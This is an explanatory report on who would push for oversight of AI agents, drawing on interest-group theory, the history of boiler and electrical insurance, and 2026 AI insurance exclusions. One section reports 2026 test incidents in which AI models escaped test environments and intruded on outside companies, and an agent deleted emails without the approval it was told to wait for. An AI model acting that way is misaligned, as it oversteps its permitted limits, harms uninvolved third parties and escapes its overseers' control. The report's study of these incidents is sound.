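# Interest groups and the demand for oversight of autonomous AI agents

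## Why it is unclear who would demand oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as making payments, changing code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human approval. Most agents run on the same large language models as chatbots, but a chatbot returns text and then waits. Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in *Designing Loyalty* (2026) that an agent receives a goal from its user and chooses the steps itself, calling outside tools, querying databases and sometimes working with other agents. For example, a chatbot asked for a holiday plan drafts an itinerary, while an agent can compare prices on several booking sites and pay for the tickets with a stored card.

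Agents vary in how much they do alone. Some pause for approval before every action, and others run a whole workflow unsupervised. Genasci Smith and colleagues call this a design choice, which may fall to the developer (the company that builds the model or agent), the deployer (the company or person who puts it to work) or the end user. Economists worry that an unsupervised agent may pursue its objective very well and still not do what its owner meant. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the objective to a contract, which can never spell out every contingency.

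Oversight includes the ways people limit, monitor and stop an agent, and answer for what it does. Permissions limit which files, accounts and tools it can reach, and approval steps make it wait for a person. Logs record its actions, while testing and audits check for faults before and after release. A shutdown control stops the agent, and liability determines who pays afterwards. Any of these can fail. In a February 2026 case cited by Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval.

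Oversight also costs money, and an approval step slows an agent down, which a buyer who wanted fast, unattended work may not welcome. Somebody therefore has to want oversight enough to pay for it or push for it, and the obvious candidates are those who lose when an agent makes a mistake.

### Who loses when an agent errs

The user often loses, like the researcher with the emptied inbox. Users can also lose without noticing. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a retailer's shopping agent, which could steer purchases toward the retailer's advertising partners while the shopper sees only a recommendation. The deployer loses when its agent damages the company's records or pays a bill twice. A business partner, such as the merchant that shipped the goods or the bank that issued the card, may bear the cost of a purchase that nobody wanted.

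All of these parties have a contract with someone in the chain and can, at least in principle, bargain over its terms. Third parties who are harmed by an agent but have no contract with its developer or deployer cannot do this, and neither can the public at large. Hadfield and Koh review laboratory and real-market studies in which pricing algorithms running independently of one another settled on prices above the competitive level. A shopper in such a market overpays a little on each purchase and has no practical way to find out.

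### The 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, four leading AI developers disclosed that agents under test had entered the systems of real companies. OpenAI was the first, reporting on July 21 that its models had escaped a closed environment during internal cybersecurity tests and entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later added that the models had also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

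The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three different organizations. A fourth case, from January, turned up in August. Meta confirmed an incident in early August, and in September Google confirmed three from May, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), configuration errors had left internet access open in the Anthropic and Meta cases, while OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet. Google's incidents resembled Anthropic's and Meta's, and the same outside testing company, Irregular, was involved in all three companies' cases.

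These tests were run without some of the safeguards that protect released products, so they are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same, but better evidence of who gets hurt. One company that Claude attacked happened to share a name with a fictional company in the exercise. Another company affected was a security firm that the model had not targeted. The firm's scanner was among 15 outside systems that ran harmful software the model had put online. Nobody could have listed these companies beforehand and told them that they had a stake in how AI developers run their tests.

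The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. A company in that position learns of its loss from the firm that caused it, depends on that firm for the facts, and cannot look up the other affected organizations. Anthropic also changed its explanation. It first attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure, but later judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing.

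Hugging Face was better placed. It disclosed the intrusion itself on July 16, five days before OpenAI came forward. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company then joined a program that gives trusted defenders access to OpenAI's models, and that Hugging Face's chief executive credited OpenAI's cooperation. Lawsuits over the incidents came later, but no organized victim class appeared. Such a class consists of people who know they were harmed by the same thing, can find one another and have a body that acts for them.

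### Why large groups stay quiet

Economists and political scientists have studied this difficulty for sixty years, starting with Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson observed that a favorable law is a collective good, which everyone in the group enjoys whether or not they helped to win it. Each member therefore does best by letting the others pay. A small group can still overcome this problem. If a campaign costs C and brings the group a gain of V, a member whose share of the gain is F will pay for the whole campaign as long as F × V is greater than C. One company with half the market may well do so. Among a million customers, nobody's share is nearly large enough, and no single contribution makes a noticeable difference.

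Olson called such large groups latent. He argued that they organize only if someone can compel members to contribute or offer them something that only contributors receive. A union with compulsory dues can lobby as a by-product of its other work, and so can a professional association whose members joined for its journal and insurance.

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry's few producers each have much at stake, while its many consumers each have too little at stake to follow the matter. Industries with enough political power use that power mainly to keep out new rivals.

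Stigler's evidence included a rule that looks like a safety measure. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. If the limits were meant only to protect the roads, they should have depended on road quality, and to some extent they did. But states with many trucks on farms also allowed heavier vehicles, and states where railroads made short hauls, the business most exposed to competition from trucks, allowed only lighter ones. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, and so did not compete with the railroad, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. The statistical evidence is less striking. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Posner (1974), in *Theories Of Economic Regulation*, considered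 the economists' account of capture the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) softened the argument and turned it into a formal model. In the model, favoring one group provokes opposition from others, and quieting that opposition uses up resources. When a regulator who wants political support raises a price, each increase wins some support from the industry and loses some among consumers, and the regulator stops where the two balance. That price is below the one that maximizes profit, because near the peak a further increase adds almost nothing to profit while consumers still resent it. The industry therefore does well but doesn't get everything it wants. Peltzman has since pointed out, as Conversable Economist (2022) recounts, that even rules with real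 health or safety benefits can favor large firms. For example, proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a big company can afford it more easily than a small one.

The worry with AI is that the largest developers will write their own rules. Dickinson (2026) makes that case in *Law Proofing the Future* and concludes that courts should rely on general law, such as liability for negligence, instead of new statutes. Developers could gain this influence without corruption, through routes such as superior expertise and the movement of staff between industry and government, which Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) list in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. A call for oversight of agents from a developer or a large customer is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the resulting rule would make agents safer.

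James Q. Wilson thought Stigler had described one case among several. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few parties or on many. The table below gives Wilson's name for each kind of politics and a hypothetical rule on AI agents as an example.

| | Benefits fall on a few | Benefits fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: a rule that moves the loss on mistaken agent purchases from banks to merchants | Entrepreneurial politics: a rule that makes a handful of developers seal off their tests, to protect whoever might be hit |
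| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: a license that keeps small agent developers out, while customers pay slightly more | Majoritarian politics: a tax-funded public register of agent accidents |

Most proposals for the oversight of agents would fall in the top right cell if their main purpose were to protect third parties. Olson's logic suggests that support for a rule is hardest to organize there, because a few companies know exactly what the rule would cost them, while the people it would protect do not yet know that they will need it.

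### How scattered interests sometimes win

Yet legislatures do pass such rules. Wilson attributed this to policy entrepreneurs, who may be legislators, activists or officials. They take up the cause of people who have not organized, use a scandal or crisis to get attention, and tie the proposal to a value that few will oppose in public, such as health or safety.

Several politicians were candidates for the role in 2026. In June, before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner circulated a draft bill under which agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. On July 23, two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example. In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure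 obligations. These efforts don't prove Wilson right about agents, because introducing a bill or sending a letter takes a politician little effort. An entrepreneur in Wilson's sense has to hold attention long enough to overcome companies that will still be lobbying after the news has faded.

In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described another way regulation can gain support. Laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays were backed by Baptists, who objected to drinking on moral grounds, and by bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally and made more money when their legal competitors were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Yandle argued that lasting regulation tends to have both kinds of supporter. For AI agents, this means that a group with a narrow commercial interest in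 oversight may do more to protect third parties than they can do for themselves, although the details of the rule are likely to favor that group.

In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull studied policy on consumer credit, retailing, medicines and farming in several countries and found that diffuse interests won far more often than Olson's theory allows. Trumbull argues that organization was seldom the real obstacle. Every group has to persuade lawmakers that its aim is legitimate, and a narrow industry lobby starts at a disadvantage because everyone can see what it stands to gain. Diffuse interests prevailed when activists, officials and some part of industry agreed on a shared story about the public good. The cases are a selection, so they cannot show how often diffuse interests go unheard, but they disprove the claim that such interests always lose. They also suggest looking for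 allies before concluding that nobody will act.

### A test for when a group pushes

These arguments fit into one rough comparison. Let L be the loss that a group would avoid if it obtained a safeguard, and p the chance that pushing brings the safeguard about (strictly, the amount by which pushing raises that chance). Let C be the cost of pushing. Finally, let S be what the group would save by shedding the risk, that is, by arranging for someone else to bear the loss. The group pushes when

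p × L > C + S

S is on the right side of the inequality because a group that pushes for oversight instead of shedding its loss gives up that saving. Some groups can do both, and they should ask whether the loss that remains after shedding still justifies the campaign: p × (L − S) > C.

Suppose an association of online retailers expects to lose $50 million on orders that agents place by mistake. It could lobby for a rule that every agent must obtain and record its user's approval before it buys. The campaign would cost $3 million and have a 20 percent chance of success, so its expected benefit to the retailers is $10 million. If they have no other way to avoid the loss, they will lobby for the rule.

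Now suppose the retailers can rewrite their terms of sale so that shoppers bear $40 million of the loss. Campaigning for oversight is worth $10 million to the retailers, but it would have to be worth more than $43 million to be the better choice. Doing both isn't worthwhile either, because a 20 percent chance of avoiding the remaining $10 million is worth $2 million, which is less than the campaign costs. The retailers therefore change their terms and drop the campaign, and the agents make as many mistakes as before.

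The $40 million loss now falls on eight million shoppers, at $5 each. As a group they would easily pass the test, because they stand to gain $8 million from a $3 million campaign and can't pass the loss on to anyone. But no single shopper will spend $3 million for an expected gain of $1. This is Olson's problem again, so the test has to be applied to whoever would actually pay for the campaign. A consumer association that already collects dues for its product reviews could weigh the cost against the combined gain to all its members.

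The other theories identify factors that change the terms of the inequality. A respectable ally raises p, as does a scandal that a capable politician uses. Strong opposition lowers p and raises C. L matters only as far as the group is aware of it, so the companies that had not noticed Claude in their systems would have put their L at zero. The test also leaves out conviction. Yandle's Baptists were not protecting their income, and neither are some of the people who press for oversight of agents.

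### Three responses

Pushing for oversight can mean demanding a public rule, that is, a duty set by statute, regulation or court decision that binds firms whether or not they agree. Senator Blunt Rochester's office was asking for such rules. They are slow to win and opponents can block them, but they can protect people who have no contract with anyone involved.

Pushing for oversight can also mean imposing a private condition, a safeguard that one firm requires of another before it will sign a contract, issue a policy or give access to a network. Anthropic did this after the incidents by setting requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Only the other firm has to agree, so a company with bargaining power can often secure the condition within weeks. People outside the agreement benefit if the safeguard also protects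 them, as a properly sealed test would, but they have no say in the terms and usually can't enforce them.

Shedding the risk means avoiding a loss by exclusion, disclaimer or indemnity, without making the agent safer. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from an insurance policy, a disclaimer denies responsibility in advance, and an indemnity requires another party to pay. The loss then moves along the chain of contracts until it reaches someone who cannot pass it on.

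## Steam boilers and electrical fires: safety rules made by insurers

An insurer takes on a business's losses for a fee. It can afford to pay for them but wants to avoid doing so, and it may start to demand precautions. Steam boilers are the classic American example. A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure, and if the metal fails, the vessel can burst and fly through the air. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper from about 1916, mentions exploded boilers that travelled half a mile. Many of the people in their path were passengers and workers who had no say in the boiler's construction or operation.

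### Steamboats and the first federal rules

The federal government acted on boiler safety before insurers did. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year.

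The 1838 act created inspectors but gave them little reason to be strict. The U.S. Congress barred anyone with an interest in making steam engines or boilers from the job. But boat owners paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, his only income from the work, and the law didn't specify what he should check. Langlois and colleagues write that inspections were often perfunctory when they weren't fraudulent. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

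Congress tried again in 1852, with a much stronger law. The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months. That may be too high, since figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of that year. The law set up a federal inspection service, and the government appointed nine supervising inspectors, according to Stein (1992) in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. Each year an inspector had to fill the boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler fails this test without exploding. The working pressure itself could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The law also required a locked safety valve, to keep the crew from tampering with it, and licenses for engineers and pilots.

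Langlois and colleagues tested both laws against records of western steamboats from 1825 to 1860. The 1838 act had no detectable effect. After the 1852 act, explosions per million person-miles were about 65 percent lower than their model predicted from the earlier trend and other factors. But the rate had already fallen by more than 90 percent between 1825 and 1851, although the early figures rest on only a few explosions a year. During that time boatbuilders had made boats safer by, for example, improving their gauges and adopting a pump that kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was at the dock.

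Some of the regulated firms wanted the new law. Western shipowners pushed for government-funded inspections and for the licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have moved some of the cost of training onto the engineers and the government. In return for stricter inspection, the owners also got rid of the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

### How the Hartford company worked

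The steamboat laws did not cover factories, where private inspection began. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, boiler users in Manchester, England, formed an association to inspect one another's boilers. It paid nothing if a boiler exploded anyway, but in 1859 another English company combined inspection with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. Munich Re, its present owner, traces the idea to a discussion group, the Polytechnic Club, whose members reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection. Because insurers had to pay for explosions, their inspectors had a reason to be thorough that the steamboat inspectors of 1838 lacked.

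The process began when the insurer took on the loss. Fitch describes an early policy that insured a factory's two boilers for $750 each and its machinery and buildings for another $2,500. The owner paid 1 percent a year, or $40, at a pressure of 80 pounds. Higher pressures raised the rate to as much as 1.5 percent, or $60.

The company's inspectors examined a boiler inside and out before it issued a policy, and they gave some boilers the same kind of water test that Congress had required on steamboats. They came back at intervals, and by Fitch's time inspections cost about half of all premium income. In 1889, according to Hartford Steam Boiler's monthly magazine, *The Locomotive*, the inspectors reported 105,187 defects, considered 8,420 of them dangerous, and condemned 478 boilers. To stay insured, an owner had to make repairs or buy a new boiler.

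The inspectors recorded defects under fixed headings, such as corrosion, fractured plates and overloaded safety valves. Between 1906 and 1915 they logged nearly 1.7 million defects, about 11 percent of them dangerous. In 1915 they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. The magazine also collected newspaper reports of explosions across the country, including explosions of boilers the company had never insured. The company could therefore learn both from fatal faults and from thousands that had not yet killed anyone.

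Finally, the company gave advice on design. In February 1890 the magazine compared two published rules for the strength of a boiler's flat end plate with the results of an English engineer's bursting tests. One plate burst at 280 pounds per square inch. The engineer's rule gave 270, while an older formula by the physicist William Rankine gave 43. The engineer had tested only a narrow range of sizes, so the magazine advised builders to avoid unsupported flat ends where possible. Where internal braces would not fit, it recommended a domed end and printed a table of the right curvature, which inspectors could use to check a boiler on site. This was only advice, but builders whose customers wanted insurance had good reason to follow it.

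Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* offers two reasons for an insurer to spend money on prevention: an insurer that finds cheap precautions can win customers with lower premiums, and once it has collected a premium, it gains from any accident that doesn't happen. These reasons don't seem quite enough to explain how much Hartford spent on inspection. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Hartford counted 180 explosions in 1889, or about one for every 550 boilers. At that rate, the factory with two boilers would have had a 1 in 275 chance of an explosion each year, and an expected annual claim of less than $15 even if every explosion destroyed everything insured. Half of its $40 premium would have gone on inspection, so the insurer would have been spending $20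 a year to prevent claims worth less than $15.

This rough calculation uses figures from different decades, but it suggests that owners were buying the inspection as much as the insurance. Fitch thought so too, and pointed out that a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being compensated for one.

For its first 17 years, Hartford was also the only boiler insurer in the United States. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that competition can discourage prevention, because after one insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival can offer them a cheaper policy. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also reports that even people who doubt that insurance improves safety accept that specialized insurers can be good at reducing losses. A general insurer that disliked the risk could have excluded explosions from its policies, but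 Hartford sold little besides boiler insurance and would have had to give up its business.

### Brockton and the boiler codes

On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the factory collapsed with about 200 people inside, and fire spread through the wreckage before rescuers could free them all. Fifty-eight people died and another 117 were injured.

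The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) states that the boiler had been insured and inspected since it was built in 1891, and that Hartford's inspector had found no defects on December 28, less than three months before the explosion. According to the New England Historical Society, the factory's newer boiler needed maintenance after a hard winter, so the engineer had fired up the old one only the day before the explosion.

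The cause appears to have been a crack in a lap joint, where two overlapping plates are riveted together. Such cracks start on the hidden surfaces where the plates touch, and they neither show nor leak until they break through the plate or reach a rivet hole. Engineers already knew of the danger. Years earlier, American Machinist had reprinted a description of a cracked lap joint cut from a working boiler that everyone had believed to be sound.

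Hartford had an interest in showing that its inspector could not have found the crack. But at the inquest, two state inspectors and three insurance inspectors agreed that no known test would have revealed it. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and put the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler.

Solving this problem required every builder to use a different joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted straps. More inspections would not have solved it. A law would apply to everyone, whereas an insurer could refuse to cover lap-joint boilers, but by Fitch's time it had a dozen competitors who might accept them, and an owner could always go uninsured.

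After a second shoe-factory explosion, in Lynn in 1906, the governor of Massachusetts demanded prompt action, according to ASME. The state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* dates the board's rules to 1908, though another ASME history dates the law to 1909. The rules included a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers. Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, and boiler makers faced the prospect of different rules in every state.

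That same year ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a uniform code. According to ASME, he also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. The committee's chairman had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME issued the code in 1914 and published it in 1915, and most states later wrote it into law. Some manufacturers fought it because it limited steam pressure. Several railroad managers wanted separate inspection rules, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia boiler maker, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

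### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers took similar steps with electricity. In the 1880s and 1890s, electric lighting brought wires, switches and fuses into buildings full of wood and cloth, where faulty equipment could start a fire. The insurers paid for the damage from many of these fires. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, came to Chicago to examine the wiring at the world's fair. The following year he opened a small testing laboratory there with money from associations of fire insurers. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, and the insurers' national association supported it in its early years.

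The main difference from boilers was what the inspectors examined. Hartford could inspect each boiler, because boilers were large, expensive and stayed in one place. Nobody could inspect every lamp socket in Chicago, and an inspector who saw a switch on a wall could not tell how it would behave when it overheated. So the laboratory tested samples of a product, listed the ones that passed and later put its label on them, visiting factories to check that production matched the sample. An insurer's inspector then only had to look for approved equipment, and the insurer could charge more for a building without it or refuse to cover it.

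UL also used the test results to write standards, and published its first, for fire doors, in 1903. In 1897, a wider group of insurers, engineers and electrical industry representatives had agreed on rules for wiring, the first National Electrical Code. Cities and states later adopted the code as law.

Manufacturers came to pay for UL's tests, an arrangement similar to the one that had failed on the steamboats. But UL's early backers were fire insurers, who would have had to pay for the damage if it had approved dangerous products. Manufacturers also had a reason to accept strict tests, because a label that insurers and city inspectors trusted helped sell their products. It is difficult to say how many fires UL prevented, because wiring practice and city inspection were improving over the same years.

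### How much was due to the insurers

The annual toll of boiler explosions did not fall between 1880 and 1889, which doesn't fit well with the view that insurers made boilers safe and the states then copied their rules. For 1880, fourteen years after Hartford opened, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gives the company's tally as 170 exploded boilers and 259 deaths. ASME counts 159 explosions in the same year. Hartford's tally for 1889 was 180 explosions and 304 deaths. The number of boilers grew quickly, however, so each one may well have become safer.

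Insured boilers probably did better than uninsured ones. Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* listed recent explosions in March 1871 and added that none of the boilers had been under the company's care. But part of the difference must come from selection, because an insurer that rejects bad boilers will have a good record even if its inspections prevent nothing. Fitch reports that thorough inspection reduced losses among boilers already insured, which is better evidence, although it comes from inside the industry.

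Fitch writes that locomotive boilers exploded very often but were "mostly uninsured". A railroad with hundreds of engines could probably absorb the loss of one, so it had less need for insurance. Crews and people beside the track were still in danger. Explosions became noticeably rarer only after the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, required its approval of how these boilers were designed, built and inspected.

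Small rural boilers were another weak spot. Sawmills and other woodworking mills accounted for 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, and the magazine's reports for late 1889 include many at sawmills, along with threshing engines and cotton gins. Some sawmills had insurance, since Fitch could compare their accident record with that of other customers, and he blamed their accidents partly on poor care. But inspecting one small boiler in a remote place cost nearly as much as visiting a large plant, and even in the early days the company charged at least $30 a year. The cheapest and most carelessly run boilers were therefore the least attractive to insure.

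The insurers contributed mostly practical knowledge. They had trained inspectors and decades of records, and their staff could explain to an inquest why a boiler had failed. Disasters got politicians to act, as Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics would predict. Boiler makers led the effort to replace separate state rules with one code, and the law extended that code to owners who would never have bought a policy. Liability law also gave insurers more reason to protect people. Hartford's earliest policies covered only property, but later ones also covered deaths and injuries, and Fitch observed that new state laws on employers' liability and workers' compensation had increased the claims that could follow an explosion.

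### Four conditions for safety through insurance

The insurers' role in boiler and electrical safety depended on conditions that many other risks do not meet. One was that the insurer had to pay when an accident happened. If an explosion wrecked an insured boiler house, the policy paid even if nobody was at fault, so the insurer's main way to save money was to prevent explosions. Liability insurance, by contrast, pays only if the policyholder is legally responsible. Trout warns that a liability insurer can also cut its costs through legal maneuvering, and cites research which found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. An insurer can avoid paying even more simply by excluding the loss from the policy, as some now do with AI.

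Inspectors also had to be able to see the causes of accidents. A trained person with a lamp can see scale, corrosion and a weighted-down safety valve, and a water test exposes many weaknesses that the eye would miss. The boiler at Brockton was insured and had passed inspection, but it had a hidden fault, and 58 people died when it exploded. Underwriters Laboratories dealt with a similar problem by testing products to destruction before anyone installed them, which works when every copy of a product behaves like the sample.

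Boiler failures were frequent in the country as a whole and largely independent of one another. Well over a hundred explosions a year, and many thousands of dangerous defects, gave Hartford enough data to learn which faults mattered. Because a cracked plate in Ohio did not make a boiler in Georgia explode, premiums from thousands of sound boilers could pay for the few that failed. But in 1894 thirty-six boilers exploded together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, and fire insurers faced the worse problem of fires that spread through whole cities. Software that thousands of companies share could also fail for all of them at once, and Trout notes that most cyber policies have low limits or exclude various kinds of catastrophe.

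Trout's evidence complicates this condition. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for frequent, small spills sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for catastrophic ones, such as leaks from storage tanks, appeared to reduce harm. An insurer facing a potentially ruinous claim has to study the risk in advance instead of waiting for data. Boilers may have combined the advantages of both cases, since an explosion was a disaster for the factory but a routine event for a large insurer. Trout finds that insurers price rare dangers fairly well if they know what to look for, as with nuclear power, and badly if they don't, as with terrorism before 2001.

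Boilers also changed slowly. Typical pressures rose from 30 to 80 pounds per square inch between 1850 and 1890, and by Fitch's time a single large boiler often replaced two or three smaller ones, but these changes took decades. An inspector trained in 1870 would still have recognized most of what could go wrong in 1890. The Brockton boiler was 14 years old when it exploded. If designs had changed every few months, the company's records would have described machines its customers no longer used.

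## Insurers and AI agents: exclusions, new cover and conditions

An insurer starts pricing cover for AI agents the same way it would for boilers. It multiplies the chance of a loss by its likely size, then adds a margin for expenses, profit and the risk that the estimate is wrong. If a company's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, and the insurer might charge $14,000.

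For agents, the 1 percent figure is mostly a guess. Companies have only recently let agents act on their own, so insurers have few past claims to learn from. EconoFact reports that insurers often doubt their ability to cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data on incidents. Developers also replace their models every few months, and an agent that behaved well on the old model may behave differently on the new one. An insurer can allow for some of this uncertainty by charging a larger margin, but that works much less well when many customers can suffer the same failure at once.

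### Why shared failures are expensive to insure

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices, so that what would have been one bad unit becomes thousands of identical claims. A single error can also lead to similar claims across companies if they all use the same model.

An insurer that sold the $14,000 policy to 1,000 companies would collect $14 million a year. If the companies' agents failed independently, it should expect 10 claims a year, costing $10 million. It would get between 7 and 13 claims in about three years out of four, and more than 20 less than once in 500 years. Leaving expenses aside, the premiums and a $6 million reserve would cover 20 claims, which makes the business quite safe.

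Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on one model, and that the danger is a 1 percent chance each year that a faulty update makes them all fail together. Each company's risk is the same as before, and average claims are still $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $1 billion, or about 71 years of premiums. To be able to pay, it needs access to nearly $1 billion at all times. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must pay them about $50 million a year, or $50,000 per customer, on a policy with an expected loss of $10,000.

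Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, but even a small shared risk can cause large losses. If only a tenth of each company's risk came from the common update, the billion-dollar year would still happen, but once in a thousand years instead of once in a hundred. Insurers cope with hurricanes by passing part of the risk to reinsurers, which balance it against unrelated disasters elsewhere. A popular model has customers in every region and industry, so losses from its failures are harder to balance this way.

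### Exclusions for generative AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. A policy that covered accidental injuries therefore at least arguably covered injuries that AI had helped cause. Insurers call this "silent AI" and dislike it because they carry a risk they never charged for.

Many insurers have responded to AI risk by excluding it from their policies. In the United States, insurers often build policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 the office published generative-AI exclusions, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. The main forms apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures someone, damages property or commits certain offenses such as libel. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*,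 published by the Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, describes the three forms below.

| Form | Where it applies | What it removes, if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

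The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a large language model fits this definition whether it acts alone or waits for approval, so the forms treat a company no better for supervising its agents well.

The words "arising out of" make the exclusions broad. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

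Courts may not read the exclusions that broadly. They generally interpret exclusions narrowly, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, and an insurer may still have to defend a customer when only some of a lawsuit's allegations involve AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the new wording.

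General liability insurance is also unsuited to many of the losses that agents cause. An agent that orders the wrong parts or deletes a customer's records usually causes a financial or digital loss, not an injury or physical damage. Such losses are more likely to be covered by errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work, or by cyber insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much wider exclusion for errors and omissions policies and policies that protect company directors. It removes cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence".

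### How widespread the exclusions are

The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. Trades Coverage found no standalone product from state-regulated insurers that would restore the cover contractors had lost.

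These are records of filings, which insurers submit to a state regulator so that they can use a form in that state. An insurer that files one form nationwide can create about 50 filings. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, treats the figure as a number of policies, which the data do not support. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that insurers often file a form to have it available, then apply it to only some customers or to none. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. The number of affected policies could be small or very large.

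Trades Coverage has something to gain from worried contractors, but other evidence supports the trend it describes. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed exclusions by April, according to Rosanes. Insuraviews, a company that sells data on insurance filings, examined more than 40,000 forms from the first months of 2026 and found many AI exclusions. Seven insurers accounted for over 60 percent of the AI filings. This evidence does not confirm the total of 4,078, which no one has independently recounted. That total is probably too low in one respect, because it leaves out insurers that cover unusual risks outside the normal state filing system.

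Regulators have seldom objected. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report by The Information that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI. Insuraviews puts approvals at just over 41 percent, but rejections at less than 1 percent. The two approval rates could be compatible if Insuraviews included undecided requests in its total. Regulators would then have approved almost every request they ruled on. Their reasons for rejecting requests included overly broad wording and a missing definition of generative AI.

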